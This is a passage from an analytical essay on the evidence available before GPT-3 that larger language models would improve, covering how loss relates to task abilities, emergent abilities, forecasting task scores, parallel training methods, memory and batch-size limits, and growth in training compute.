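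Some of this optimism came from groups that stood to benefit from larger models. NVIDIA sells the processors that large models need, and the GPipe and Megatron-LM papers both presented software for splitting such models across processors. The papers still reported unfavorable results, including the diminishing returns and the BERT model that got worse with size. After GPT-3, NVIDIA and Microsoft together trained a model with 530 billion parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) cites the earlier improvements from size as the reason.

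Branwen wanted scaling to work, but he drew a gloomier conclusion from the same models. He admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that they had led him to expect the gains to fall off before 100 billion parameters. Despite the published scaling laws, he thought the results from GPipe, Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG, Salesforce's CTRL and Google's chatbot Meena showed that the curves "had started to bend".

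He doesn't show how he reached that view, but it was reasonable, because in each series with several published sizes, the latest increase in size had brought a smaller gain than the one before. However, the models had little else in common. T5 learned to fill gaps in text and then trained further on the test tasks, GPipe learned from pairs of translations, and only Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG predicted the next token, as GPT-3 would. The token counts and tests also differed. All of these results were consistent with either a smooth power law or a curve about to flatten.

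Telling the two apart would have required training one design at many sizes, with enough text for each, and using a test on which even the best models could still improve. Kaplan and colleagues came much closer to that with models no larger than GPT-2. Their small controlled experiments were a better guide to GPT-3's loss than models up to eleven times larger. The larger models supported a more modest claim, that greater size usually still helped, up to 17 billion parameters, when training was stable and the data suited the task.

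## Whether lower loss would bring useful abilities

By January 2020 it was fairly safe to predict that loss would keep falling, but GPT-3 would be worth its price only if better text prediction also made a model better at answering questions, translating or doing other things people wanted. This assumption had the weakest support of any in the scaling bet. The scaling laws didn't cover it, and the direct evidence came from small models, a few tests, and tasks that mostly resembled text prediction.

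### What an average can hide

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a skill that matters for only a few of them barely affects it, as Branwen's pronoun example showed. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045. Retraining the same model from a different random start changes the loss by about 40 times as much, so someone watching the loss curve would not notice that the model had learned to add.

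Conversely, a model that gets slightly better at predicting common words can lower its average loss by 0.02 nats without gaining any skill that a user would notice.

Kaplan and colleagues left open how loss relates to performance on language tasks. They compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies are behind it.

They also gave a reason to think small gains might matter. Adding random tokens to every passage would raise both a model's loss and the lowest possible loss without changing what the model has learned, so the gap between the two is a better measure of learning than the loss itself. If the lowest possible loss, which nobody could yet estimate, were 1.6 nats, a fall from 1.8 to 1.7 would cut the loss by less than 6% but halve the gap.

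### GPT-1's scores during training

The earliest relevant evidence from a Transformer came with GPT-1 in 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues got answers from the model before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked which next word the model gave a higher probability, "positive" or "negative". For exam questions, they chose the answer the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.

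They repeated four such tests at intervals during pretraining, and the scores rose steadily. Loss falls during training, so the model got better at these tasks as it got better at prediction, although nobody had trained it on them. An LSTM tested the same way had more erratic scores.

However, the experiment followed a single model through training, so it did not show what a larger one would do. It also started from an untrained network, and improving on that is much easier than raising GPT-1's final performance to a useful level.

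### Why fine-tuned scores were evidence for a different claim

GPT-1's best-known results came after fine-tuning, when it set records on 9 of 12 datasets. Without pretraining, the same network's average score on a set of language tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. BERT, T5 and NVIDIA's BERT-style models later added to this evidence, and their scores generally rose with size.

Those results show that a pretrained model is a good starting point for training a specialist model on thousands of labelled examples. The bet on GPT-3 was that one model could do many tasks from an instruction or a few examples. A fine-tuned model's score reflects both what it learned in pretraining and what it learned from the labelled examples, including any accidental patterns in them, like those Niven and Kao found in the argument test used on BERT.

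On CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages, a fine-tuned system based on BERT was close to the human score of 89 in early 2019, while GPT-2, with no training on the task, scored 55.

The fine-tuned results were still evidence that larger models learned more in pretraining, because otherwise they probably wouldn't have fine-tuned better. This supported paying for a large model that each user would then adapt with their own data, a useful product but a less ambitious one than OpenAI had in mind.

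### Common sense from word probabilities

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." A reader knows that "it" refers to the trophy, and that changing "big" to "small" would make it refer to the suitcase. The test's designers intended it to be too hard to solve with simple statistics about words.

In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, Trinh and Le (2018), working at Google, replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and picked the version to which a recurrent language model assigned the higher probability. Scoring only the words after the replacement usually worked better, because otherwise a model could give the "trophy" version a lower score just because "trophy" is a rare word.

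A combination of 14 models got 63.7% of the 273 questions right, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system and 50% for guessing. Single models trained on general text scored between 51.3% and 56.4%. With so few questions, the score from guessing typically varies by about three points, so the weaker of these models may have been no better than guessing.

Changing the training text made a much bigger difference. Trinh and Le selected about a million web documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions, though the documents did not supply the answers. A single model trained on them scored 62.6%, so the choice of text added about six points. The experiment did not test the effect of size.

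Trinh and Le also checked which words decided the outcome. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, the special word (such as "big") was one of the two that most favoured the right answer. They took this as a sign of a good grasp of common sense. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that the paper had three serious flaws and that data-driven methods could not be serious models of such reasoning.

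Eight months later, GPT-2 raised the record to 70.7% without training on text chosen for the test. It answered about 19 more questions correctly than the 14 models combined. OpenAI found only one schema whose answer GPT-2's training text gave away. The result was decent evidence that better language models have more of whatever ability the test measures, but a gain of 19 questions is limited evidence for a forecast.

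### GPT-2 at four sizes

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues tested four sizes of the GPT-2 design without fine-tuning, so their paper was the best source on whether larger models could do more. They claimed that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks", meaning by a similar amount each time model size was multiplied by a fixed factor.

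The clearest results came from tests in which a model had to fill in a missing word. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in the Children's Book Test, it chooses from ten options for a word removed from a story.

| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's Book Test, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 87.7% | 83.4% |
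| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 8.6 | 63.2% | 93.3% | 89.1% |

Every score improved with model size, except for a tiny dip on common nouns. But these tests are very close to the model's training task. They show that models that predict text better on average also predict difficult words better. A buyer would care more about whether those models gain other abilities.

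On tasks further from prediction, even the largest model did badly.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (average ROUGE, a measure of overlap with human summaries) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 31.6 for its first three |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | slightly higher for replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary |
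| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that search documents for the answer |

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's summarisation results rudimentary and said that, without task training, the model was "still far from use-able" in practice. Even its respectable score on CoQA came partly from simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

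Some results were encouraging despite the failures. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article raised GPT-2's summary score by 6.4 points, so a prompt could steer the model towards a task. GPT-2 could also translate some French, even though the team had tried to remove pages in other languages and left only about 10 megabytes of French. It answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model, and it got 63.1% right among the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

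A reader could take these results as the start of a trend or as a list of things language models couldn't do. Radford and colleagues leaned towards the first reading. They observed that on tasks such as question answering and translation, models begin to beat trivial methods only when they are large enough. If so, a small model's near-zero scores were weak evidence that a large model would fail, but they were no evidence that it would succeed.

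### A chatbot whose perplexity tracked human ratings

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), published the same month as OpenAI's scaling laws, directly compared perplexity with people's opinion of a model, which the earlier work had not done. It described Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of social-media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the two percentages. The second question was meant to catch evasive replies, since workers judged that a program that only ever replied "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time.

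The team trained versions that differed in depth, training time and design, and compared their perplexity with their ratings. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings in free conversation (R² = 0.93) and 94% on a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and a rating of 72%, compared with 86% for people. The researchers were surprised, because recent work had found that other automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement.

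The correlation is impressive, but it comes from a handful of versions of one chatbot, Meena, all trained on the same conversations. It may not hold for other models or other text. The rating was also close to the training goal. Meena learned to predict what a person would say next, and the crowd workers judged whether its reply was something a person might reasonably say.

Adiwardana and colleagues thought human-level conversation might be within reach if perplexity kept falling, but wrote that it was unclear whether the trend would continue. They raised the score from 72% to 79% without lowering perplexity, by filtering the replies and adjusting how the program chose among them. Meena was good evidence that GPT-3 would converse more naturally, but weak evidence that it would gain other abilities.

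### GPT-3 as the first real test

When OpenAI trained GPT-3, it was still testing whether lower loss would bring useful abilities. Brown and colleagues wrote that loss "correlates well with many downstream tasks" and called it "plausible" that the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt would improve with scale as strongly as loss had. They trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and gave them all the same tests.

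On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. On CoQA, where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it got 71.2% right with examples in the prompt and no documents to search, matching or beating fine-tuned models that also had no documents. Averaged over 42 tests, scores with examples in the prompt rose faster with size than scores without them, so larger models were making better use of the examples. Results from smaller models had given little indication of how much the examples would help larger ones. On LAMBADA, examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised the largest one's by about 10.

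Arithmetic improved much more abruptly.

| Parameters | TriviaQA, few-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7% | 2% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 5% |
| 2.7 billion | 42% | 9% |
| 6.7 billion | 52% | 12% |
| 13 billion | 58% | 56% |
| 175 billion | 71% | 100% |

Someone who had stopped at 6.7 billion parameters would have concluded that the model could barely add. On three-digit addition, even the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of the sums right, while the full 175-billion-parameter model got about 80%. There was no model between those two sizes, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually over the thirteenfold gap.

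Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of GPT-3's correct answers. But GPT-3 had not fully learned how to add, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums right.

Scores on other tasks hardly improved. In ANLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three possible answers. All the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance, and the full model reached only 40% on its best round. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full model scored 49.4%, where guessing would have given 50%. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 was also far below fine-tuned systems on RACE, a set of reading questions from Chinese school exams.

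GPT-3 therefore confirmed the hypothesis for most of the tasks its builders tried. The loss curve stayed close to the forecast, but nobody could tell from it which tasks would improve smoothly, which would improve suddenly and which would stay at chance.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere collected such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Their examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and the WiC benchmark. The first model they found to score above chance on WiC was Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's training compute. PaLM's result showed that GPT-3's failure on WiC was not a permanent limit of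 next-token training.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument needs only a little arithmetic. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is L, it gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−L). An exact-match score requires every token to be right, so for an answer of k tokens:

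accuracy ≈ e^(−kL)

Suppose that every tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token on some task.

| Size, relative to the smallest model | Loss per token | One-token answers right | Five-token answers right | Ten-token answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 29% |

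The underlying improvement is the same in every column, but with ten-token answers, a model shows almost no sign of the skill until it is a hundred times larger, when it seems to acquire it.

Schaeffer's team checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jumps in addition and multiplication became smooth curves. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. In a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

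This is a strong reply to the claim that jumps are inherently unpredictable, and Wei's team had already noticed that loss on some of these tasks was improving while the scores were still flat. It is a weaker argument that emergence is unreal. A customer who wants a correct sum gets little from one that is wrong by a single digit, so the product's value depends on the abrupt curve. Some jumps also remain when the scores are continuous. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported tests on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with such scores.

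A developer deciding whether to build a larger model can miss real progress by scoring small models only on exact answers, so it is worth measuring the probability that they give to the right answer. This works only for tasks that the developer has already thought of and written a test for.

### Forecasting task scores since GPT-4

OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems before the model finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was accurate, though it left out the hardest problems. OpenAI also reported a counterexample, a task on which earlier models had got worse with size but GPT-4 did much better.

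Later studies have explained much of why such forecasts sometimes fail. The relation between loss and ability depends heavily on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mix of text have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size, training time or architecture. Each task has its own curve relating loss to score. The shape of the curve varies greatly between tasks and isn't always predictable, and on some tasks models with lower loss score worse.

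The curve depends on the training text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises earlier forecasts for ignoring this, since models trained with the same compute on different text can get different scores. In 2018, Trinh and Le had already improved their scores on Winograd schemas by training on a different collection of documents. OpenAI also changed the mix of text between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which limits how well anyone could have predicted GPT-3's abilities from GPT-2's.

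Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how task scores depend on loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. These findings are the best reason to doubt that a low loss guarantees any particular skill.

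*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives more reason for optimism. It replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens, because averaging the losses discards useful information. On 66 tasks, the network's accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on kinds of models and tasks that it had not been trained on.

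The two results are compatible. Many scores can be forecast to within a few points, but an average error of that size still allows large errors on individual tasks. Planners can therefore predict whether models in general will improve much more reliably than whether a particular skill will appear.

### What OpenAI could have forecast in 2019

The neural-network forecaster couldn't have been used in 2019, because it learned from many public models that didn't exist yet. But a simpler method was available, which Meta later used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Meta forecast the loss on a task's correct answers, then used models it had already tested to convert that loss into a score. GPT-2's published results are enough to try this for LAMBADA, because the perplexity in the table gives the loss on the missing word.

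A power law fitted to all four GPT-2 sizes and extended to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives a LAMBADA perplexity of 2.3. A fit to only the two largest sizes gives 3.0, which matches GPT-3's zero-shot perplexity. A straight line fitted to GPT-2's losses and accuracies converts these forecasts into an accuracy of 76% to 79%, and GPT-3 scored 76.2%.

Some of that agreement is luck, because OpenAI's common-word filter raised GPT-2's accuracies but was not used for GPT-3, and the two models trained on different text. Still, a reader of the GPT-2 paper could have forecast this score well with simple arithmetic more than a year before GPT-3. The same calculation would have missed the 86.4% that GPT-3 reached with examples in the prompt, since OpenAI had not measured how the benefit of examples changed with model size.

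Forecasts for factual questions would have been much less accurate. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of Natural Questions correctly, and the smallest model about 0.8%. A model with 175 billion parameters should answer about 10% if each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points, or about 87% if it multiplies the score by the same factor. Two results aren't enough to show which rule is right. GPT-3 answered 14.6% without examples in its prompt and 29.9% with them. Measuring the probability the earlier models assigned to the right answers would probably have narrowed the range, but their scores were too close to zero to show how that probability would translate into a score.

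The GPT-2 paper didn't test arithmetic, so there was no trend to extrapolate. If someone had tested it, scores for exact answers would have been close to zero, and only a score that gave partial credit might have shown a trend. In 2019, then, OpenAI could have forecast large gains on tests that resemble prediction and reasonably expected some improvement in answering questions. It could not have known that a larger model would learn to add, or how much the model would gain from a few examples in the prompt. Those were among the results that made GPT-3 more than a better predictor of text.

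## Whether a model of a hundred billion parameters could be trained

In early 2020, the processor that laboratories typically used had barely a hundredth of the memory needed to train GPT-3. But Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had published methods for dividing a model among many processors, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how large a model those methods could train.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

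Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated how much memory a processor needs for each parameter in a standard setup. That setup uses Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting parameters, and mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with fast 16-bit numbers and keeps 32-bit copies for accuracy.

| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter |
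|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient (how a small change in the parameter would affect the loss), in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| A running average of the gradient | 4 |
| A running average of the gradient's square | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters fit in 3 gigabytes of memory, but training them takes 24 gigabytes. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters takes 2.8 terabytes. NVIDIA's V100, the processor used in most of the work below, had up to 32 gigabytes of memory, so training GPT-3 would fill 88 V100s before processing any text.

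Processing text takes additional memory, because the processor keeps intermediate results, called activations, to calculate the gradients. GPT-2's activations take about 60 gigabytes for 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each. Keeping only some activations and recalculating the rest reduces this to about 8 gigabytes, but adds about a third to the computation. Even then, the activations of a 100-billion-parameter model take around 60 gigabytes for the same number of passages.

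OpenAI had run into the memory limit at less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. For models with more than a billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues replaced Adam with an algorithm that stores less information about past gradients.

### Splitting the text, the layers and the matrices

The most common way to use many processors was data parallelism, in which every processor holds a complete copy of the model. Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Mesh-TensorFlow*, describe each training step as follows:

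1. Each processor calculates gradients from its own share of the batch.
2. The processors add up their gradients and share the total.
3. Each processor makes the same update to its own copy of the model.

Data parallelism, which gives each processor a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, works well across many processors, but only if the whole model fits on each one. On a 32-gigabyte V100 GPU, the limit was about 1.4 billion parameters.

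GPipe, Google's software for pipeline parallelism, gives each processor a different group of consecutive layers. On its own, this saves memory but not time. As *torchgpipe* (2020) points out, a processor with later layers must wait for those with earlier ones. GPipe therefore cuts each batch into micro-batches, and a processor starts on the next micro-batch as soon as it has passed on the last. With K processors and M micro-batches, the share of time that processors spend idle is:

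idle share = (K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

Splitting a batch into 32 micro-batches cuts the share of time that eight processors are idle from 87.5% to 18%. With 32 micro-batches, Huang and colleagues trained a Transformer 3.5 times as fast on eight processors as on two.

GPipe fitted a Transformer with 83.9 billion parameters, almost half as many as GPT-3, into the memory of 128 Google processor cores. This was a test of capacity, and the largest model with reported results had 6 billion parameters. The 83.9-billion-parameter model was also easier to split than GPT-3 would be, because it had 1,663 narrow layers and GPT-3 would have 96 wide ones. GPipe needs each layer to fit on one processor. One GPT-3 layer has 1.8 billion parameters and takes 29 gigabytes to train before counting activations, which would leave just 3 gigabytes for them on a V100.

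Wide layers are easier to handle if several processors share each matrix. Much of a layer's work consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. In NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, each processor holds some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. It then does the following:

1. It multiplies the input by its columns, which gives it complete values for some of the intermediate results.
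2. It applies the nonlinear function to those values.
3. It multiplies them by its rows of the second matrix, which gives it part of every output.
4. It adds its parts to those of the other processors.

Splitting the first matrix by rows would give each processor only partial sums after the first multiplication. The processors would have to exchange and add these sums before applying the nonlinear function, because applying it to each part and adding the results would give a different answer. The attention mechanism is easier to split because it already consists of separate units called heads.

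Shazeer's team used matrix splitting to train a 4.9-billion-parameter model on 512 Google processor cores, which ran at over half their theoretical maximum speed. Shoeybi and colleagues trained their 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100 processors, using 64 copies of the model, each spread across eight processors. Together the processors performed 15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 76% of what they would have managed if none had to wait for another.

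However, matrix splitting requires communication in every layer, so it depends on fast connections. On the cluster that Rajbhandari's team used, links within a server carried 300 gigabytes per second, but links between servers carried only 12.5. When the team split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers with NVIDIA's software, each V100 ran at less than 5% of its maximum speed.

Shoeybi and colleagues expected models above 16 billion parameters to need more memory than a server with 16 processors had. They suggested spreading such models over several servers by splitting each matrix across a group of processors and dividing the layers among the groups. For GPT-3, eight processors could share each matrix, and 16 such groups could take six layers each. One copy of the model would occupy 128 V100s and use 22 of the 32 gigabytes of memory on each. Google had tested dividing the layers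 and NVIDIA had tested splitting the matrices, but neither paper reported training a model with both methods.

### ZeRO and the trillion-parameter calculation

Data parallelism stores the same 16 bytes per parameter on every processor. ZeRO, which researchers at Microsoft published in October 2019, removes this duplication in three stages. The last column below applies their formulas to GPT-3.

| Divided among N processors | Bytes per parameter on each | GPT-3 on 1,024 processors |
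|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2,800 GB each |
| 32-bit copies and running averages | 4 + 12/N | 702 GB each |
| Gradients as well | 2 + 14/N | 352 GB each |
| 16-bit parameters as well | 16/N | 2.7 GB each |

In the first stage, each processor updates only its own share of the parameters and sends the results to the others. In the second, it keeps only the gradients for that share. Neither stage adds communication. In the third, a processor fetches parameters just before it needs them and discards them afterwards, which increases communication by half.

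Only the third stage would fit GPT-3 on V100s without splitting its matrices, and Microsoft had not released it by May 2020. The first two stages would be enough if 16 processors shared each matrix, which would take about 24 gigabytes of memory on each processor. In a revision of the paper that month, Rajbhandari and colleagues reported running models of up to 170 billion parameters this way on 400 V100s. For models of 8 to 100 billion parameters, each processor averaged about 38 trillion operations per second. These tests measured speed and memory use. The largest model the paper describes training from start to finish is Turing-NLG. The revision appeared too late to influence OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3.

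Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that, with all three stages, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 V100s, but they expected training it to take more than a year. NVIDIA had trained BERT-Large in 67 minutes on a cluster of that size, and a trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much computation for each piece of text, so training it on the same amount of text would take 140 days. They thought a larger model would probably also need more text and longer passages. They wrote that a developer would need a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second to finish in a reasonable time.

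### How many processors a batch can occupy

Adding processors shortens training only if each batch holds enough text to keep them busy. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens. If each copy of the model took 128 V100s, 1,000 processors would hold nearly eight copies, and each copy would get 200 passages per step. By GPipe's formula, with one passage per micro-batch, the processors would be idle 7% of the time. With 10,000 processors, each copy would get only 20 passages, and they would be idle 43% of the time.

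A larger batch would keep them busier, but the extra text might teach the model little. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found a way to estimate when that happens. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the batch could have come from. If the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step nearly twice as useful. If the batch is very large, any two batches give almost the same gradient, and doubling the batch wastes computation. The turning point lies near the gradient noise scale, which in its simpler form is:

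noise scale = total variance of the gradient between examples / squared length of the true gradient

The progress made in one step is then roughly:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

A step achieves 9% of the maximum possible improvement in loss when the batch is one-tenth of the noise scale, half when the batch equals the noise scale, and 91% when it is ten times the noise scale. With a batch equal to the noise scale, training to a given loss takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

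The noise scale grows as training nears its lowest loss, because the true gradient shrinks while the gradients from individual examples still differ about as much as before. Early in training, the model can learn which words are common from almost any passage. Later, it learns different things from different passages and needs more of them to find an adjustment that helps on average. Larger models reach lower losses, so they should be able to use larger batches and therefore more processors.

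Across image, game and language tasks, the simpler formula predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. McCandlish and colleagues admitted that its derivation rested on "many unfounded assumptions", and their only language models were single-layer LSTMs. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the same approach still worked for Transformers, and fitted a formula for the critical batch size, the turning point for a full training run:

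critical batch size = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens

By this formula, cutting the loss L by 10% raises the useful batch size by about 65%. At GPT-3's forecast loss of 1.76 nats, the formula gives a useful batch size of about 13.5 million tokens, four times the batch OpenAI used. The absolute number is rough, since the formula gives nearly 4 million tokens for the largest models in the paper, compared with the 1 to 2 million stated in its text.

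If the formula is right, batches of 13.5 million tokens would cut the idle share on 10,000 processors from 43% to 15%. But the model would then need about twice as much data, and so twice as much computation, as with very small batches. OpenAI could therefore have expected a much larger cluster to shorten the run, though at a higher total cost.

### Three to six months on a thousand processors

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so the training time depends on the number and speed of the processors. The V100s that trained NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.5 trillion operations per second each, or 23% of their theoretical maximum. That figure probably overstates their useful speed. The time Shoeybi and colleagues report for each pass through the text implies a run of about nine days, for which the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D gives only 19 trillion useful operations per second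 for each processor. Recalculating activations probably explains most of the difference, because the rule doesn't count that work.

| Speed of each V100, in trillions of operations per second | Basis | 1,000 V100s | 10,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | NVIDIA's training time | 191 days | 19 days |
| 29.5 | NVIDIA's reported speed | 123 days | 12 days |
| 38 | Microsoft's tests with up to 100 billion parameters | 96 days | 10 days |

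Li did the same calculation for a single V100 at an assumed 28 trillion operations per second and got 355 years. The estimates for 1,000 processors are reasonable, since the tests used 400 and 512 processors. Those for 10,000 are optimistic because they depend on each processor staying as fast in a cluster about 20 times larger.

### What could still go wrong

A developer could check the memory plan and the speed with little compute, by running the full-sized GPT-3 for a few hundred of its 94,000 steps. Numerical stability was harder to test. The deep translation models that Huang and colleagues had to stabilise trained normally for a few thousand steps, then made extremely overconfident predictions. The gradients became huge or stopped being valid numbers, which eventually destroyed what the models had learned. A trial long enough to catch such a fault in GPT-3 might have used a few per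 cent of the budget, but it would have missed one that appeared at step 60,000.

Mixed precision adds to the risk because a 16-bit number can't exceed about 65,000 and very small gradients round to zero. NVIDIA's software rescaled the loss during training to keep gradients within range and also capped their size. These precautions were enough at 8.3 billion parameters, but nobody had published a test of them on a language model 20 times larger.

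Hardware failures were a more predictable problem. Shazeer's team designed its software for "identical, reliable processors", but when processors work in step, one failure can stop them all. At an illustrative rate of one failure per processor every five years, a 123-day run on 1,000 processors would have about 67 failures, or one every 44 hours. Losing half an hour of work each time would waste about 1% of the run. With 10,000 processors, the run would take a tenth of the time and have the same number of failures, but they would come every four or five hours and waste more than 10% of the run.

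Hardware failures and unstable training did both occur at this scale. In 2022 Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta trained OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, on 992 newer processors. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When the loss rose sharply, they returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate.

Saved copies of a model don't help with a mistake that nobody notices until the end, such as the bug that left test questions in GPT-3's training data. Retraining GPT-3 on 1,000 processors would have taken Brown and colleagues three to six months.

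### What is known about GPT-3's hardware

OpenAI disclosed little about the cluster. According to Li's summary of the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI trained all the models on V100s, using part of a cluster Microsoft provided. It split the larger models both within matrix multiplications and across layers, the combination NVIDIA's team had suggested. In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors, but it didn't mention GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet published.

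In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google gave a speed of 24.6 trillion operations per second for each V100, a figure they said came from OpenAI. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take 148 days on 1,000 processors or 14.8 days on 10,000, the number Patterson's team used in its own calculation. The speed lies between the two estimates based on NVIDIA's model, so OpenAI could have used results published before GPT-3 to forecast fairly well how long the run would take on a cluster of a given size.

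## Whether compute and money would keep growing

By early 2020, published methods were probably good enough to train a model of GPT-3's size, but someone had to pay for it and its successors. Each further improvement in loss multiplies the compute needed, so scaling could continue only if budgets grew or computing got much cheaper. OpenAI had been arguing since 2018 that training compute was already growing very fast.

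### OpenAI's 15 systems

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in 2017. Compute had grown more than 300,000-fold over that period. The best-fitting trend was a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the whole period.

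When a paper gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in the network. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency, usually 33%. AlexNet allowed both calculations:

- 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 6 operations comes to about 0.0054 petaflop/s-days
- 2 processors × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 comes to about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

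They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the total increase is 300,000-fold.

The choice of systems matters more, because Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so their line describes the largest training runs. None of these systems was a Transformer language model, and the only two language systems were for translation. OpenAI listed the original Transformer separately, among important results that needed little compute, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 would use about 41,000 times as much.

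OpenAI attributed the growth in compute partly to better chips but mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million, and companies already owned or could afford much larger fleets. OpenAI concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but said that no one could tell from past trends how long it would last.

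In November 2019 OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The faster trend covered only about five of the 58 years of data. The extension added no systems newer than AlphaZero, so the data were two years out of date when OpenAI was preparing GPT-3.

### How long anyone could afford the trend

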